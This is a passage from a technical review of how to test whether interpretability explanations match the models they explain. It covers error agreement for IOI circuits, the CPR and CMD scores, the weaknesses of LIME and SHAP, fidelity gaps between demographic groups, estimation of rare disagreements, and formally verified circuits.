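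The additions did more than shift the circuit towards the wrong name. A constant shift that reduced correct agreement by the same amount reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, and random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3%. However, the extended circuit is a much longer explanation, with 89 combinations of head and position instead of 26. Its advantage over the reweighted ACDC circuit may also come partly from its different starting point.

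Zhang and colleagues then traced where the 137 recovered errors came from. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, such as the bone, and this changes the signal from the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Inserting only that changed signal into the manual circuit made it give the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. In another test, they replaced the information from the object with information from the word "snack", and the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement with the steering heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

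Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected, based on the kisses and necklaces, that something outside the circuit responds to the object, and the recovered errors support this. An auditor could not have learned this from a circuit that gave the right name.

### Whether a circuit has to explain errors

Some researchers deliberately exclude prompts that the model gets wrong. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) found and tested its greater-than circuits only on prompts where the model's prediction was valid, so error agreement is undefined for those circuits. In another part of their benchmark, which looks for where a model represents particular concepts, Mueller and colleagues also drop prompts that the model gets wrong. They argue that analysing a mechanism generally makes sense only if the model can do the task well.

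There is a reasonable case for rewarding such an explanation. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' mistakes with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. If errors arise that way, a circuit that isolates the sound mechanism should not reproduce them, so its low agreement with the model on errors is not a defect. The circuit explains how the model succeeds, but it should not be used to predict when the model will fail.

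The IOI errors are harder to separate from the sound mechanism. In 120 of the 137 recovered cases, the heads that normally produce the right name received a different signal and produced the wrong one. The manual circuit includes those heads but omits an input that affects them, so it is an incomplete account of the sound mechanism as well as of the errors.

High error agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is good. Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit can match the model on a single prompt while computing a very different function. Reproducing many particular errors by chance is harder, but the constant shift reproduced some of them without any mechanism. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test.

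### Separate scores for performance and resemblance

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used the word "faithfulness" for two aims: finding circuits that perform the task well, and capturing every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. The benchmark has a separate score for each aim. Both scores use normalised faithfulness, f, measured at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections.

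- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, or ∫ |1 − f| dk, where k is the share of connections kept. Zero is best.

If a series of circuits matches the model at every size, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0. If every circuit favours the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, CPR rises to 2, which counts as an improvement, but CMD rises to 1, which counts as a failure.

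No series of circuits can have both a very high CPR and a very low CMD, because CMD is always at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists one method with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI in Gemma-2. A CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.2, so the two figures must come from different series of circuits. Different methods also led the competition on the two scores. An ensemble of several methods was strongest on CPR, while a method that filtered out connections with inconsistent effects was especially strong on CMD.

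The choice of score can change which of two methods looks better. MAttr, the method described in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), leads the benchmark's public ranking with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. *Slaying the Hydra* compared MAttr's released circuits with those from its own method on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model. But when 1 − CMD was summed over the twelve combinations, MAttr scored 1.0 and the other method 9.1, out of a possible 12.

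MAttr's training maximises the preference for the right answer, so its circuits are good at what CPR measures. Arora and colleagues themselves warn that f can rise far above 1 at some sizes and make up for poor results at others. They propose also counting how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the alternative. This count keeps a few huge values from dominating, but it still rewards a circuit for correcting the model's errors.

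When a circuit scores higher than the model it explains, the mismatch is easy to mistake for success. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a circuit of 189 heads with a margin of 0.89 on one version of its task, compared with 0.55 for the intact model, and treats the circuit as complete within the layers it studied. The result is good evidence that those heads are enough to do the task, but it also means that something outside the circuit lowers the model's margin, and an auditor would want to know what it is.

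CMD is the better of the two scores for an auditor, but it doesn't measure error agreement. Like other scores based on averages, it can be close to perfect for a circuit that corrects most of the model's errors, such as the manual IOI circuit. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections are the ones small enough to read, but CMD gives them only about 1% of the total weight. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting correct agreement and error agreement separately at each circuit size, along with the number of prompts behind each rate, so that readers can decide how much weight to give errors relative to correct answers.

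## Where do local explanations such as LIME and SHAP go wrong?

LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs. Their explanations can match the model well on those inputs but poorly on the ones the reader cares about.

### How LIME weights its samples

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a 0.4 chance of repaying, so the bank refuses her a loan. LIME explains the refusal by fitting a linear formula to the model's outputs on made-up applications. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. LIME draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and spread in the bank's data, whoever the applicant is. It then gives less weight to made-up applications that are further from the real one. It fits the formula by minimizing the weighted squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients.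 The fitted coefficients are the explanation.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* writes the weight as exp(−r²/σ²), where r is the distance from the real application and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls. LIME's default σ is 0.75√n for n features. An application that differs from the real one by one standard deviation in every feature is √n away. Its weight is exp(−1/0.75²), or about 0.17, so this rather different application still has about a sixth of the influence of an identical one.

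LIME weights disagreements by how similar each made-up input is to the real one, regardless of how much harm the disagreement would do. Suppose two made-up loan applications are equally close to the real one. One has slightly less debt, which is enough for the model to approve it. The other has a slightly different age, which hardly changes the output. LIME gives both the same weight, although only an error on the first would mislead the applicant about how to get the loan.

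Reducing σ doesn't fully solve the problem. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) found that LIME's surrogate can degenerate as σ approaches zero. This is probably because LIME draws its samples from the whole population, so few are very close to the applicant. Once nearly all the weights are tiny, the penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero.

Laugel and colleagues illustrated the problem with two interlocking crescents of points. They used LIME to explain three predictions in different parts of the data. LIME's fitted boundaries all had similar slopes, even though the model's boundary ran in a different direction near each point. Their alternative finds the nearest input that the model classifies differently and draws samples around that input. They scored each surrogate's agreement with the model in a small region around the explained point, where 1 is perfect agreement.

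| Data | LIME | LIME with a smaller σ | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Sampling at the decision boundary is closer to weighting disagreements by their consequences, because a small change there alters the decision. But the nearest boundary may not be the useful one. If the smallest change that would get the applicant her loan is being five years older, she would learn more from a boundary she can reach by paying off debt.

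### Why SHAP always matches the model

SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the output for this applicant among the features. With n features, the explanation has the form

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ,

where φ₀ is the average output and each other φ is one feature's contribution. To find the contributions, SHAP adds the features one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages over all possible orders. In practice it usually approximates this average.

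Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt, and its average output is 0.7. The expected output is 0.8 given only the applicant's income, 0.5 given only her debt, and 0.4 given both.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Debt, then income | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Average (SHAP) | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

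The contributions must add up to the model's output (0.7 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.4), because every order starts at 0.7 and ends at 0.4. Contributions of −0.3 for income and 0 for debt would add up equally well, so the match doesn't show whether SHAP has credited the right feature. In this example, income gets zero only because its two effects cancel, and the applicant could wrongly conclude that the model ignores income.

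In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) nevertheless included SHAP in a comparison of how well explanations match the model's outputs. SHAP scored 100% on every data set, as they expected, because a match is guaranteed when the explanation uses all the model's features.

Properly testing an explanation requires changing the model's input. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, add a little noise to every feature except the few that the explanation ranks highest, then measure how much the model's output changes. If it changes a lot, the explanation has missed something important.

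### Errors close to the explained point

Burger's surrogates, described earlier, had about twice the average error close to the points they were meant to explain. He shows how an overall score hides this by dividing the neighbourhood into regions:

overall error = sum over regions of (share of samples in the region × error in the region).

| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Mean squared difference | Skill |
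|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The closest region contributes 0.043 × 0.1094 ≈ 0.0047, or about 9% of the overall error. Doubling the error there would raise the overall error only from 0.0536 to about 0.058.

The last column shows what Burger calls Target-Model Skill. It works like R², but the baseline for every region is the model's average output over the whole neighbourhood. The surrogates had about three-quarters less error than this baseline across the whole neighbourhood, but only about a quarter less close to the explained points. At the points themselves, where the model's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, the surrogates were off by 0.19 on average.

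These surrogates were plain logistic models with no weighting by distance, so LIME's figures could differ. The samples were also widely scattered, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction on data only about three units across. But the problem gets worse with more features, because fewer samples land near the explained point. With this much noise, the share of samples within 0.3 of that point falls from about 4% with two features to only about one in 700 million with ten.

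### Impossible inputs

Some of the inputs that shape a local explanation could never occur. Burger added random noise to five features from Adult, a US census dataset often used to test income predictions. With independent Gaussian noise, 72.9% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss had become negative. Many people have neither, and for them noise around zero makes each value negative half the time, so the chance of at least one negative value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Preserving the correlations between features made no real difference (73.2%), but sampling from the 150 most similar real records eliminated the violations.

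LIME's own sampler broke a physical constraint only 0.2% of the time, but on a different set of features that excluded capital gains and losses. An anomaly detector still flagged 35.9% of its samples, compared with 10.1% of real records. Burger then scored the surrogates on real people similar to the one whose prediction they explained. LIME's mean squared difference was 0.017, compared with 0.006 for surrogates fitted to resampled real records. He doesn't attribute the gap to the odd samples alone, because the two samplers also differed in how widely they searched.

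Unrealistic inputs can be useful for checking how a model handles strange data, but that is not the purpose of explaining a loan decision, and a disagreement about someone with a negative capital gain harms nobody. Such inputs still affect LIME's coefficients, and a dishonest developer can exploit them by building a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on artificial ones. Dai and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built a model whose discrimination LIME and SHAP failed to reveal.

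### Squared error and the cost of a decision

The squared difference between two probabilities can be read as a cost. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, penalises a probability p by (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model's probability f is correct and someone uses the surrogate's probability g instead. The expected penalty is

f(g − 1)² + (1 − f)g² = (g − f)² + f(1 − f).

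Using f itself would have cost f(1 − f), so the extra penalty, which Burger calls regret, is exactly (g − f)².

The mean squared difference therefore weights disagreements by their consequences for anyone whose losses follow the Brier score, but a bank's losses don't. Suppose a bank gains 1 if a loan is repaid and loses 1 if it is not. Approving a loan has an expected gain of 2f − 1, so the bank approves whenever f is above 0.5. The last column shows what the bank would lose by following the surrogate instead of the model, assuming the model is right.

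| Model | Surrogate | Squared difference | Same decision? | Bank's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0004 | No | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.0841 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 | No | 0.80 |

The squared error between 0.99 and 0.70 is 210 times that between 0.51 and 0.49, but only the smaller gap changes the decision. That change costs the bank almost nothing, because approving and refusing are nearly equally good for it at 0.51. It matters much more to the applicant, because it determines whether they get the loan.

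A small squared error limits the bank's loss. If the decision changes, f and g are on opposite sides of 0.5, so f is closer to 0.5 than to g, and the bank loses at most 2|f − g|, which is 0.04 when the squared error is 0.0004. A small error doesn't protect the applicant, because even the smallest disagreement can turn an approval into a refusal.

Every point Burger explained was within 0.01 of the threshold, so a wrong decision at any of them would cost this bank at most 0.02. The bank could reasonably ignore those errors. But a refused applicant who wants to know what would change the outcome needs the surrogate to be accurate close to the threshold.

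### Gaps between demographic groups

The regions in Burger's formula could also be groups of people. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often LIME's surrogate matched the model's yes-or-no prediction at the point being explained, then compared the rates across groups. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four data sets, normally without group membership as an input. The gaps below are in percentage points.

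| Data | Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression: gap between groups | Neural network: gap between groups | Neural network: worst group's shortfall from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,842 census records (Adult) | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| 20,427 law students | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| 21,139 intensive-care patients | Death | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
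| 6,150 defendants | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

With five groups, the gap is the average over all pairs of groups. The gaps were small for logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can easily copy, and for two of the four neural networks.

The group with the worst explanations was sometimes the majority. In Adult, the worst group was 6.9 points below the average and 20.6 below the other group. The average weights each group by its size, so the better-explained group must make up 6.9/20.6, or about a third, of the people. That is roughly the share of women in Adult, so LIME was less accurate for men.

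Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps with a method called Just Train Twice. It fits a surrogate, finds the samples the surrogate misclassifies, multiplies their weights and fits again. This reduced the gaps for the neural networks on three data sets, although the improvement was statistically significant only for Adult, and only at the 10% level. It did not help with the defendants. The method gives more weight to inputs on which the model is hard to copy, which may not be the ones where errors are harmful.

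They also simulated an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation. These are the assumed chances that the officer decides correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

If the model is right 90% of the time, a poor explanation lowers the officer's accuracy by about 2.2 points. In the most unequal case, one sex always gets good explanations and the other gets them 70% of the time, so the officer's accuracy differs between the sexes by 0.3 × 2.2 ≈ 0.7 points. That is about 200 extra mistakes among 30,000 applicants of the sex that gets worse explanations, in line with Balagopalan and colleagues' estimate of over 200 for the 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a typical year.

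The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The figures for good explanations come from a study of beer reviews, and those for poor explanations are guesses. With the same figures, poor explanations would help if the model were right less than about 52% of the time, because they would lead the officer to distrust it. The simulation shows how a fidelity gap could harm one group, but it provides little evidence about the size of the harm.

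### Later studies of group gaps

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) repeated the LIME measurement on Adult with its own models, trained on equal numbers of men and women. The gap between the sexes was 6.7 to 7.8 points for neural networks, about a third of the earlier figure. For logistic regression it was 4.6 to 6.3 points, roughly double the earlier figure or more. The gap therefore seems real, but its size depends on the set-up.

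They also used simulated data to look for causes of the gap. Increasing a group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% hardly affected the gap when group membership wasn't an input to the model. The gap depended much more on whether the same feature predicted different outcomes in different groups. When this difference was large, the gap reached 27.6 points for a neural network without group membership as an input and 5.9 for one with it. So collecting more data from the worse-explained group may not help, and leaving group membership out of the model's inputs can make its explanations less equal.

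Other studies measured fidelity by changing the input. Dai and colleagues found group differences in explanation quality more often for complex models. SHAP was one of the methods more likely to show these differences across their measures, but it showed no gap between groups on Balagopalan and colleagues' measure.

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five language models. They measured how stable and simple the explanations were, and tested their faithfulness by removing or masking the words each explanation ranked as important. Scores differed significantly between male and female inputs in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and random seed, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The differences persisted in models trained only on a gender-balanced data set. But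 in two of the four data sets the model's task was to identify gender, so gendered words mattered more than they usually would.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that language models writing explanations made mistakes on certain feature values, whoever the person was. Because those values were more common in some groups than in others, error rates differed between groups. This gap is a regional error, and correcting the explanations for those values would reduce it without treating any group differently.

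### Do newer versions test what matters?

Recent attempts to improve LIME mostly use more flexible surrogates or different samples. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) does both. Its method, HF-LIME, draws samples from a distribution centred on the point being explained and fits a formula made of straight segments. Averaged over five data sets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's root mean squared error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method. LEMON draws samples in the same way but fits a linear formula, so the flexible formula seems to account for a good part of the improvement.

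They scored all three methods on 50,000 new samples from the same kind of distribution that HF-LIME uses for fitting. On their credit data, which has 15 features, LIME's default width is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2.9 to every standardised feature. Few real applicants differ that much. For a neural network at this width, HF-LIME's error was 0.31 and LIME's was 0.65. LIME did worse than a surrogate that always outputs 0.5, whose error can never exceed 0.5. At a width of 0.1, the errors were 0.009 and 0.032. These samples are much closer to the applicant, but they may be too close to include any change that would get her the loan.

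*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces LIME's linear formula with a decision tree that has gradual splits. R² on the artificial samples rose from 0.297 to 0.960 for Californian house prices but fell from 0.865 to 0.713 for house prices in Ames, Iowa, so a more flexible surrogate is not always more faithful. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, found that there was no standard way to evaluate them and that many studies compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

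Neither HF-LIME's comparison nor the one with neural decision trees tests whether the surrogate correctly predicts what would change a decision. An easy, direct test for the refused applicant would be to find the smallest reduction in debt that the surrogate predicts would get her the loan, make that change to her application, and see whether the model approves it. The share of applicants the model still refuses after such a change would measure an error that matters to them, and it could be high even when the surrogate has a high R².

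## How can disagreements be found in rare states?

Weighting has no effect on a disagreement that never appears in the test. Suppose a surrogate and its model agree on 10,000 independent inputs. If the true disagreement rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^10,000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.0003. The test therefore rules out any higher rate with 95% confidence. In general, n independent samples with no disagreements give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

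This is an excellent result for the agreement rate, which is almost certainly above 99.9%, but the expected loss could still be high. If a disagreement can cause a loss of 10,000, a surrogate that disagrees at the upper bound of 0.0003 would lose 0.0003 × 10,000 = 3 per decision on average. A surrogate that disagreed on one input in 100, losing 1 each time, would lose only 0.01 per decision. Lowering the bound on the first surrogate's expected loss to 0.01 would take 3 million clean samples.

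The samples also have to be independent, and 10,000 states from 50 games are not, because states from the same game resemble each other. When only the games are independent, finding no disagreements in 50 of them gives an upper bound of about 6% on the chance that a game contains a disagreement.

### Bounding a percentile

Circuits seldom match a model exactly, so researchers usually want to know how large the differences get. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst errors of three circuits and also calculated how many samples are needed to put an upper bound on a percentile of the KL divergence. Their method is to sort the sampled divergences and use a value slightly above that percentile as the bound. For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, the bound is the value 99.5% of the way up the list.

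This value is too low only if unusually many samples fell below the true 99th percentile. Each sample has a 99% chance of falling below it, so the number of samples that do has a binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability that the value is too low. The last column below is calculated the same way.

| Percentile | Confidence | Margin | Samples | Value that serves as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
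| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 | Largest |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 | 6th largest |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 | 16th largest |

The first row is the 3/n rule again, since 3/59 is about 5%. The largest value from only 299 samples would also bound the 99th percentile, but usually more loosely.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reused the same prompts across the million pairs in their main experiment, so the pairs are not independent. They suggest counting the pairs as 1,000 samples, which they consider an underestimate. That count gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005.

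No number of samples can bound the maximum in this way, because a bound on the 99.9th percentile doesn't limit the remaining 1 case in 1,000. With the IOI pairs matched as in the original study, the divergence was 3.85 at the 99.9th percentile, 5.34 at the 99.99th and 8.83 for the worst pair, and another million pairs might include a worse one. The average cost can't be bounded either unless costs have a known ceiling. If the ceiling is 10,000 and 99% of decisions cost nothing, the other 1% could still raise the average to 100 per decision.

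*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates beyond the largest observed value. It fits extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in a sample, to predict how risks grow as people use a model more. The forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries. For example, if prompts about kisses and necklaces activate parts of GPT-2 that prompts about other objects don't, a curve fitted to prompts about computers and drinks would not predict the failures on kisses and necklaces.

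### Drawing rare cases more often

Importance sampling deliberately draws rare inputs too often and then corrects for it. Write p(x) for how often input x occurs in use, q(x) for how often the tester draws it, and c(x) for the cost of the surrogate's disagreement on x, which is zero if the surrogate matches the model. Then

expected cost = average, over inputs drawn from q, of c(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a driving policy meets black ice in one state out of 10,000, and the surrogate disagrees with the policy in a fifth of the icy states and nowhere else. The true disagreement rate is 0.00002, so a test on 1,000 states sampled at their normal frequency has a 98% chance of finding no disagreements. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 states icy, the test finds about 100. To correct for the extra ice, the tester weights each icy state by its normal frequency divided by its frequency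 in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate is then 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true rate. The typical error is about 10%, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 5.6 million states to be as precise. If each disagreement causes a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 0.2 per decision, with the same percentage error.

But the tester has to know which kinds of states to sample. If the surrogate also goes wrong in fog and q never produces fog, the estimate omits those errors, and nothing in the result shows that they are missing. If q produces fog very rarely, the estimate is right on average but almost always too low. Suppose fog occurs in one state out of 1,000 but the tester draws it only once in a million. A test on 1,000 states will then almost certainly miss it. If one foggy disagreement does turn up, it counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, and the estimated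 disagreement rate jumps to 100%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this risk by mixing the original model into the distribution they sampled from. They estimated how often language models give harmful answers by sampling from altered versions that give such answers more often, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also found that two models swapped places in a safety ranking after about 1,000 answers per query, so rare cases can reverse a comparison between models.

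For an extracted policy with accurate action values, the tester could draw states in proportion to the loss from the worst action, which is the weight VIPER uses in training. The tester can safely skip states where no action loses anything. But this method only samples states already collected.

### The instability of weighted scores

Heavy weights make a score depend on a few cases. Suppose a surrogate makes minor mistakes, each with a weight of 1, on 2% of inputs, and a serious mistake, with a weight of 10,000, on one input in 10,000. Its true weighted error averages 1.02 per decision. A test on 10,000 inputs will find one serious mistake on average, but the number varies between tests.

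| Expensive mistakes found | Probability | Agreement rate | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | About 98% | About 0.02 |
| 1 | 37% | About 98% | About 1.02 |
| 2 | 18% | About 98% | About 2.02 |
| 3 or more | 8% | About 98% | 3.02 or more |

Two teams could test this surrogate equally carefully and report losses that differ by a factor of 50, even with almost identical agreement rates. Separate tests of two equally good surrogates would find different numbers of mistakes that cause large losses 69% of the time, making one surrogate look much worse by chance. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about a million inputs.

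The raw agreement rate is more stable than the weighted score, which is an argument for using it, but it measures something less important. With only 10,000 inputs, a researcher testing whether a change to the surrogate helped can detect a one-point change in agreement but has little chance of detecting a halving of the harm from disagreements. Capping the weights would make the weighted score more stable, but it would also hide the serious mistakes. It is more informative to report the agreement rate alongside the number of serious mistakes the test found and an upper bound on their rate.

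The same problem arises in research on rare outputs of language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small model's top answer will be a particular token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score for this task that can give extra weight to rarer tokens. At one setting, a token that is ten times rarer gets ten times the weight. A one-in-100,000 token turns up about 43,000 times in 4.3 billion inputs, but a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times, so chance can easily shift its measured probability by half. The extra weight therefore goes to the least reliable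 measurements, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge.

They also found that the best method depended on whether overestimates or underestimates were more serious. Importance sampling, the best approach in 2024, often found no examples of the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. A method called QLD, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, tended to overestimate. Their own method, GA-AMLS, approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities, so five stages with a probability of one in ten each give one in 100,000. GA-AMLS did best or tied for best when the two errors counted about equally, but QLD did better when underestimates counted more. Under the loss Wu and Hilton used, an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Someone checking a surrogate before letting it control a car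 would probably also prefer to overestimate.

None of these methods was designed to compare a surrogate with a model, but they could be used for this by treating different answers to the same input as the rare event.

### Running the surrogate

If the surrogate will replace the model, the most direct approach is to let the surrogate act and compare its choices with the model's in the states it reaches, as VIPER does during training. The resulting disagreement rate applies to the surrogate's actual use. However, ordinary runs spend nearly all their time in common states, so they can miss disagreements in rare ones.

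Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, borrowed a remedy from physical simulations. They stop a language model partway through many responses and continue more often from the ones that seem to be heading for the rare event. The same procedure would suit a surrogate in any simulator that can save and copy its state. For a surrogate that drives cars, it would work like this:

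1. Start 100 cars, each with a weight of 0.01, and let the surrogate drive for a while.
2. Group the cars by how likely a costly disagreement seems. Suppose one is drifting towards a cliff and 99 are driving normally.
3. Continue with 50 copies of the drifting car, each with a weight of 0.01/50 = 0.0002, and 50 cars drawn at random from the others, each with a weight of 0.99/50 = 0.0198.
4. Repeat this at regular intervals. At the end, add up the weights of the cars that had a costly disagreement.

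The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the cars, and a poor grouping only makes it noisier. The environment needs some randomness, such as traffic or wind, because a surrogate that always makes the same choice in the same situation would otherwise drive all 50 copies the same way.

Another advantage of this method for consequence-weighted scores is that the same runs still give an unbiased estimate if people later change their minds about which disagreements matter most. An importance sampler built around the old definition may rarely draw the cases that now matter. Liu and colleagues warn that such methods can fail when the definition of the event changes.

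### Searching for failures

An adversarial search looks for inputs on which the surrogate and the model disagree, for instance by changing one word at a time to widen the gap between them. A single success proves that the surrogate can fail, and the example may suggest why, but a failed search proves much less. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. No feasible search would catch a surrogate that was wrong only on inputs with that hash. The error would hardly matter in ordinary use, but it could matter a great deal if someone had planted such an input on purpose.

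A search also ignores how often an input occurs, so the worst state it finds may be one that no game can reach. Wu and Hilton point out that a tester can turn a search method into an importance sampler if they can calculate p(x)/q(x) for the inputs it produces. They did this with other researchers' algorithm for finding prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. This estimates a rate instead of listing failures, but it still depends on the search succeeding.

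### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a fault didn't exist and instead found it, though testing had missed it. They trained a network to play a simplified version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, and copied the network into a tree with 31 nodes. The network had a perfect score over 50 games, and the tree also played perfectly.

They then described the tree and the physics of the game to Z3, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical constraints. This was possible because the tree and the physics can both be written as linear rules, each applying in its own region. Z3 searched for a case where the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, falls, and does not come back up within a fixed number of steps. If there were no such case, the tree could never lose, because each successful return would lead to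 another.

Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not lose from that start, so the tree and the network must choose different moves at some point. Z3 therefore exposed a disagreement without analysing the network. Fifty perfect games would only have put an upper bound of about 6% on the chance of losing, so the test results are consistent with the counterexample.

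Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix the fault by either adding a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the problem region or making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took just under 5 seconds. But they could not tell whether the network had losing starts of its own. The proof also requires an exact description of the environment, which they did not have for Atari Pong.

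Proving that a tree matches the network is much harder than proving that the tree never loses, because the solver has to analyse the network too. Bastani and colleagues used a network verifier to measure how far five Pong states could change before a network chose a different action. Four of the measurements took between 12 and 649 seconds, compared with under 3 seconds for a tree, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

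### Circuits with guarantees

In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), published a method that proves agreement between a circuit and the full network. They start from a few images and define a region containing every image that differs from one of them by at most a small amount in each pixel. A circuit is input-robust if

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every image x in the region,

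where f(x) is the network's output, g(x) is the circuit's with everything else held at fixed values, and δ is a stated tolerance. In the main classification tests, the output is the logit of the correct class. To check the condition, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and pass it to a verifier. They remove components one at a time and keep each removal only if the verifier can still prove the condition.

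They compared these circuits with ones found by checking only the original images, three per circuit.

| Task | Full network | Largest pixel change | Tested circuits: size | Tested circuits: share that held throughout the region | Proved circuits: size | Proved circuits: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Just over 30 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
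| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits held throughout the region by construction and were only slightly larger, but finding the others took less than half a second. But three images are a very weak test. Checking several thousand altered copies as well would have made the comparison fairer, and might have caught many of the failures with a fraction of the computation a proof needs.

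Many of the failures may also have been harmless, since a logit can move by more than δ without changing the network's answer. For the handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition closer to the decision, which required the winning class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. Of the tested circuits, 73.0% met this condition, compared with 19.2% for the δ condition.

The guarantee covers infinitely many images, but even at 0.015, the largest change in the table, they are all nearly identical to the few that the researchers chose. A rare state that resembles none of the chosen images is outside the region, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Widening the region makes the circuit harder to read. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05 for the digits, the average circuit grew to 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network, and took 28 minutes to find.

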